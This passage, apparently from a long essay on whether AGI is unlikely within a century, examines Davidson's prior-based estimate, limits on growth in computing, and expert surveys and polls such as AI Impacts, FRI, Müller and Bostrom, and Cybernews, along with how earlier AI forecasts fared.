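The first-trial probability strongly affects the result. Davidson chose his by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals, such as technologies that a whole research field was trying to build. He considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives a range of 9% to 37%. Laplace's original rule starts at 1/2 and would give 58%, but it would also imply that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the field's first year.

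Counting years also treats 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Davidson therefore tried other kinds of trial, such as each 1% increase in total research to date or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. As a simpler example, suppose one trial is the average amount of research done per year since 1956, and researchers now do five times that much each year. Even if research never grows again, the next hundred years contain 500 trials instead of 100, and the chance of AGI rises from 21% to 500/869, or 58%.

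Davidson's combined estimate was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Counting only years from 2021 would have given about 4% and 18%. His other versions therefore change the estimate most in the near future, when he expected research and computing to grow fastest.

Davidson deliberately left what AI can do out of the calculation, so it would give the same 21% if no program had advanced beyond the chatbots of the 1960s. He meant the figure as a starting point to which a forecaster adds other evidence. If a forecaster accepts 21% but thinks the progress since 1956 is four times as probable if AGI is coming within a century as if it isn't, their estimate should rise to just over 50%. They should then reject the claim that AGI is unlikely within a century.

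### What happens when computing growth slows

Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AGI will become less likely each year after about 2030 depends on how fast companies can keep adding computing power. He estimated that the computing power used for leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the computing a dollar buys had grown by about 27% a year. At that rate, a company that quadruples its computing power each year has to spend about 3.1 times as much each year. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model one year would have to spend about $310 billion five years later, roughly what the Apollo program cost in today's money.

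Electricity is a similar constraint. Between two generations of Nvidia chips about three years apart, computing per watt rose by a factor of 1.8, or about 22% a year, so quadrupling computing every year takes about 3.3 times as much power each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt data center would have to grow to nearly 4,000 megawatts in five years, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. Chips are also improving more slowly than they used to. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote executives of leading chip companies saying so, and TSMC, the main manufacturer, expected only about 10% more transistors per unit of area from its 2025 generation. The amount of new text people write doesn't quadruple every year either, so companies have to find other training data.

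Companies can delay the slowdown by training for longer or moving chips from other uses, but not indefinitely. Fourfold growth seems unlikely to continue through the 2030s. Many forecasts depend on whether it does, because Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that models based on computing trends now center on the 2030s for AGI.

Critics of the argument mostly accept that spending can't grow this fast for long, but they think AI research done by AI will make up for it. One critic of the 2023 paper considered such automation among the most important factors in any forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already addressed this objection with examples from history. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuels steam engines, and computers help design better computers, but neither feedback loop caused a sudden explosion of growth. Sanders added that a company of 400 people with half its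 work automated could do the work of 800, which is useful but not revolutionary. AI companies could also hire millions of capable people today but don't, so he thinks a shortage of money limits research more than a shortage of talent.

A commenter answered that an AGI that cost as much as a human worker would be worth much more than another employee, because it could work around the clock and developers could copy it at will. The evidence from 2026 lies between these positions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which is faster than Sanders's examples would suggest but far short of an explosion.

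Slower growth would also still produce large increases in computing over time. If spending stopped rising and chips continued to improve by 27% a year, the same money would buy about 11 times as much computing after a decade. Even at 10% a year, it would buy nearly 14,000 times as much after a century.

The effect on a long forecast depends on how far the yearly chance of AGI falls. Suppose the chance is 6% in each year from 2027 to 2032, or 31% in total. If it then drops to 1% a year, AGI is still 73% likely by 2126. To keep the total below 50%, the yearly chance would have to fall to about a third of 1% and stay there for 94 years. The slowdown is a good reason to expect a long wait if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s. It supports the claim that AGI is unlikely within a century only if one also expects better algorithms, cheaper chips and more researchers to achieve very little after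 that.

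## What surveys and forecasters say about dates beyond 2100

Few people work out a forecast step by step, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. Surveys record what researchers expect, whatever their reasoning, so they give some idea of how many informed people think artificial general intelligence is unlikely within a century.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine learning conferences four times. It asks them when machines will be able to beat people at every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and when machines will be able to beat people at every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). The table shows when the researchers' combined forecast gives each a 50% chance of having happened.

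| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Years from survey to FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 74 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reported its results. Some of the older figures differ by a year or two between reports.

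Only the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) put the 50% date more than a hundred years away. The 2098 date falls within this century, so neither combined forecast in the latest survey supports the claim that artificial general intelligence is unlikely within a century.

These dates are the years in which the average of all respondents' forecasts reached 50%, not what a typical researcher answered. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, entering "never" as 100 million years, and then averaged the curves.

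Averaging in this way can make late dates very unstable. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that a milestone will arrive by 2060 and 45% are sure that it won't arrive before 2200. The average passes 50% by 2060. If a tenth of all respondents move from the first group to the second, it doesn't pass 50% until after 2200. Real answers are less extreme, but this may help explain how the FAOL date moved 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Because of the averaging, we also can't tell from the 50% date how many researchers think AGI is more than a century away.

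The 2116 date also depends partly on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Nobody in the second half gave a probability for any date after 2073, so their estimates for later dates come from the fitted curve.

### Why full automation comes so much later

Grace and colleagues call the gap between HLMI and FAOL surprising, because occupations are made up of tasks. They don't know what causes it, but they point to differences between the questions.

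Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people answering the FAOL question may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters. But this would add about 70 years only if they thought a long interruption very likely.

The FAOL question also came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case just before answering could easily lead them to give a later date. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own, followed by the sciences. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in programming and mathematics.

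A third possibility is that respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For example, they may have pictured HLMI as a system that does well on separate tests and FAOL as one that runs a hospital ward. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, the same mistake Sarma and colleagues made.

Other answers are also inconsistent. The combined 2023 forecasts give later dates for machines doing the jobs of surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task in those jobs. Different groups answered some of these questions, but chance differences between random groups are unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

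The wording mattered even within the HLMI question. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked how far each researcher's own field had come toward human level, the question behind Hanson's estimate. At a constant rate of progress, the median field would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, so the FAOL date looks like the outlier. Researchers probably don't have a firm forecast for either milestone, though, since their answers shift by decades when the wording changes.

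### A forecast of what other experts will say

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting events). Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists.

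AGI here means a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

Panelists also estimated when this agreement would come if it came before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by their 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

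The panelists were predicting what other panelists would say, so the remaining 20% is not the chance that AGI will fail to arrive this century. Someone certain that AGI will exist by 2090 would still answer 75% if they saw a one-in-four chance that most of the panel will deny it. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible might expect a convincing imitation to fool the rest of the panel, and could answer 90%.

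The 20% also includes futures in which AI can do nearly all office work but falls short in one occupation or costs ten times as much as a person. It also includes futures in which AGI arrives between 2100 and 2126, which would still be within a hundred years. These cases suggest that the chance of AGI within a century, by a looser definition, is higher than 80%. The possibility that the panel will wrongly agree that AGI exists suggests a lower chance.

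The Forecasting Research Institute once blurred this distinction in its wording of the 23% figure that Mathers cited against Bouchard. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

A median of 80% also doesn't show how many panelists gave less than 50%. That number would be a better count of those who doubt AGI will arrive this century.

### How many people say "never"

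Some polls have offered "never" as an answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one from a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, where 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty of them (41%) chose "never", and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". "Every other aspect" could include emotions or consciousness, so some of those who chose "never" may have believed that machines could one day do all human work.

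In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date the 170 respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2040. Seven of them (4.1%) said the chance would never reach 50%.

A larger group, 16.5%, said the probability of AGI would never reach 90%. This is a weaker claim, because someone who thinks AGI has an 85% chance of eventually arriving would also make it. Yet 17.8% ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to such machines. Some of them must still have given a year for the 50% chance, so these answers are not very reliable either.

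Someone can think AGI is unlikely within a century and still expect it eventually. For *Architects of Intelligence*, published in 2018, Martin Ford collected 18 estimates of the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They ranged from Ray Kurzweil's 2029 to Rodney Brooks's 2200, with an average of 2099. Seven were after 2100, but three of those were 2118, exactly a century after the book came out, so only four people gave a date more than a hundred years away. Ford chose his interviewees for their prominence, so this share may not hold for researchers in general, but the four dates show that the view had serious supporters in 2018.

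The newest poll is from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Four (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years.

| Poll | Answer closest to the century or impossibility claim | Share |
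|---|---|---|
| 2006 conference | Machines will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The chance will never reach 50% | 4.1% |
| Ford, 2018 | An even chance comes only after 2118 | 22% (4 of 18) |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AGI cannot be achieved | 3.9% |

The definitions and the groups differ too much for these polls to show a trend. The Cybernews poll also had only 103 respondents, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. They range from people who have published peer-reviewed papers to people who contributed to a preprint, and those willing to answer a news site's online questions may have unusual views.

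### Doubts about the method are more common

The skeptics' best-known statistic comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is strong support for the route claim among researchers at the time, but the question gave no deadline.

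Some people doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews survey, about 52% of respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said it already exists or will arrive within five years. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers, presumably because they think the breakthrough has happened or will happen soon. The AAAI figure is therefore weak evidence that AGI is ten years away, and even weaker evidence that it is a hundred years away.

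### People who forecast AGI around 2030

Several prominent forecasters expect AGI much earlier than the survey medians. Demis Hassabis gives it about an even chance of arriving by 2030. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had a median forecast of around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On Metaculus, the median forecast for a general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

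Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. That is a long timeline in this debate, but AGI in 2060 or 2070 would still arrive well within a century.

These forecasters have usually thought about the question for much longer than the average survey respondent. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it, and Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build it. Their forecasts are useful for the arguments behind them but are weak evidence of how common such views are.

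Formal models give a wider range of dates than these people do. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the earliest median from a model was 2052, based on comparing AI with the brain, and the latest was after 3000, based on how often researchers have new insights. Two other models, one of them Davidson's, gave medians after 2100. The forecasters in the same review gave medians from 2039 to 2060, so the claim that artificial general intelligence is unlikely within a century has more support among the formal models. But Davidson deliberately left what AI can already do out of the model.

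### Who did not answer

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this is normal for such a large survey of specialists and notes that a similar survey in 2025 got 4%. Low response rates are a problem mainly if the people who don't answer have different views from those who do. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

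For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People who had studied in Asia were also underrepresented, and those who responded expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the survey's forecast date slightly earlier.

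According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants. These researchers see new systems first, but they have a financial incentive to be optimistic. The survey also invites few philosophers and cognitive scientists, since most of them publish elsewhere, so it leaves out many of the people who make the arguments about bodies, meaning and computation.

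Müller and Bostrom did include such a group, participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Their median date was 2048, only eight years later than the median for the whole survey. But about half of those invited did not answer, including Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the conference, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

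If other strong skeptics refused for the same reason, the 4.1% figure for "never" is too low. If non-respondents were three times as likely to give that answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 10%, still a small minority. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to test whether non-respondents were more skeptical.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

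In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about when machines would have intelligence at the level of an adult human. The surviving figures, which don't add up to 100%, show that 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50 years and 25% chose more than 50 years. Of these groups, only the most cautious was right. The poll is a good reason not to treat a majority's expectation of AGI as proof that it will come.

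Respondents to more recent surveys have often expected particular abilities to arrive later than they did. At an AGI conference in 2009, the median participant gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade exam by 2030. By 2023, GPT-4 was close to expert level on a test in 57 subjects. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof three years after the survey. The proof may not strictly count, because mathematicians directed OpenAI's agents and the survey required AI to work without further human input. But the researchers had clearly misjudged which task was harder.

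The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious on a question about an even shorter period. In spring 2026 it predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, but if the task length kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours by about the end of 2026.

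Even a good record on such questions may be little evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted that progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict next year's benchmark scores and still be wrong about how much further AI has to go. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and most people who make one will not live to see whether it was right.
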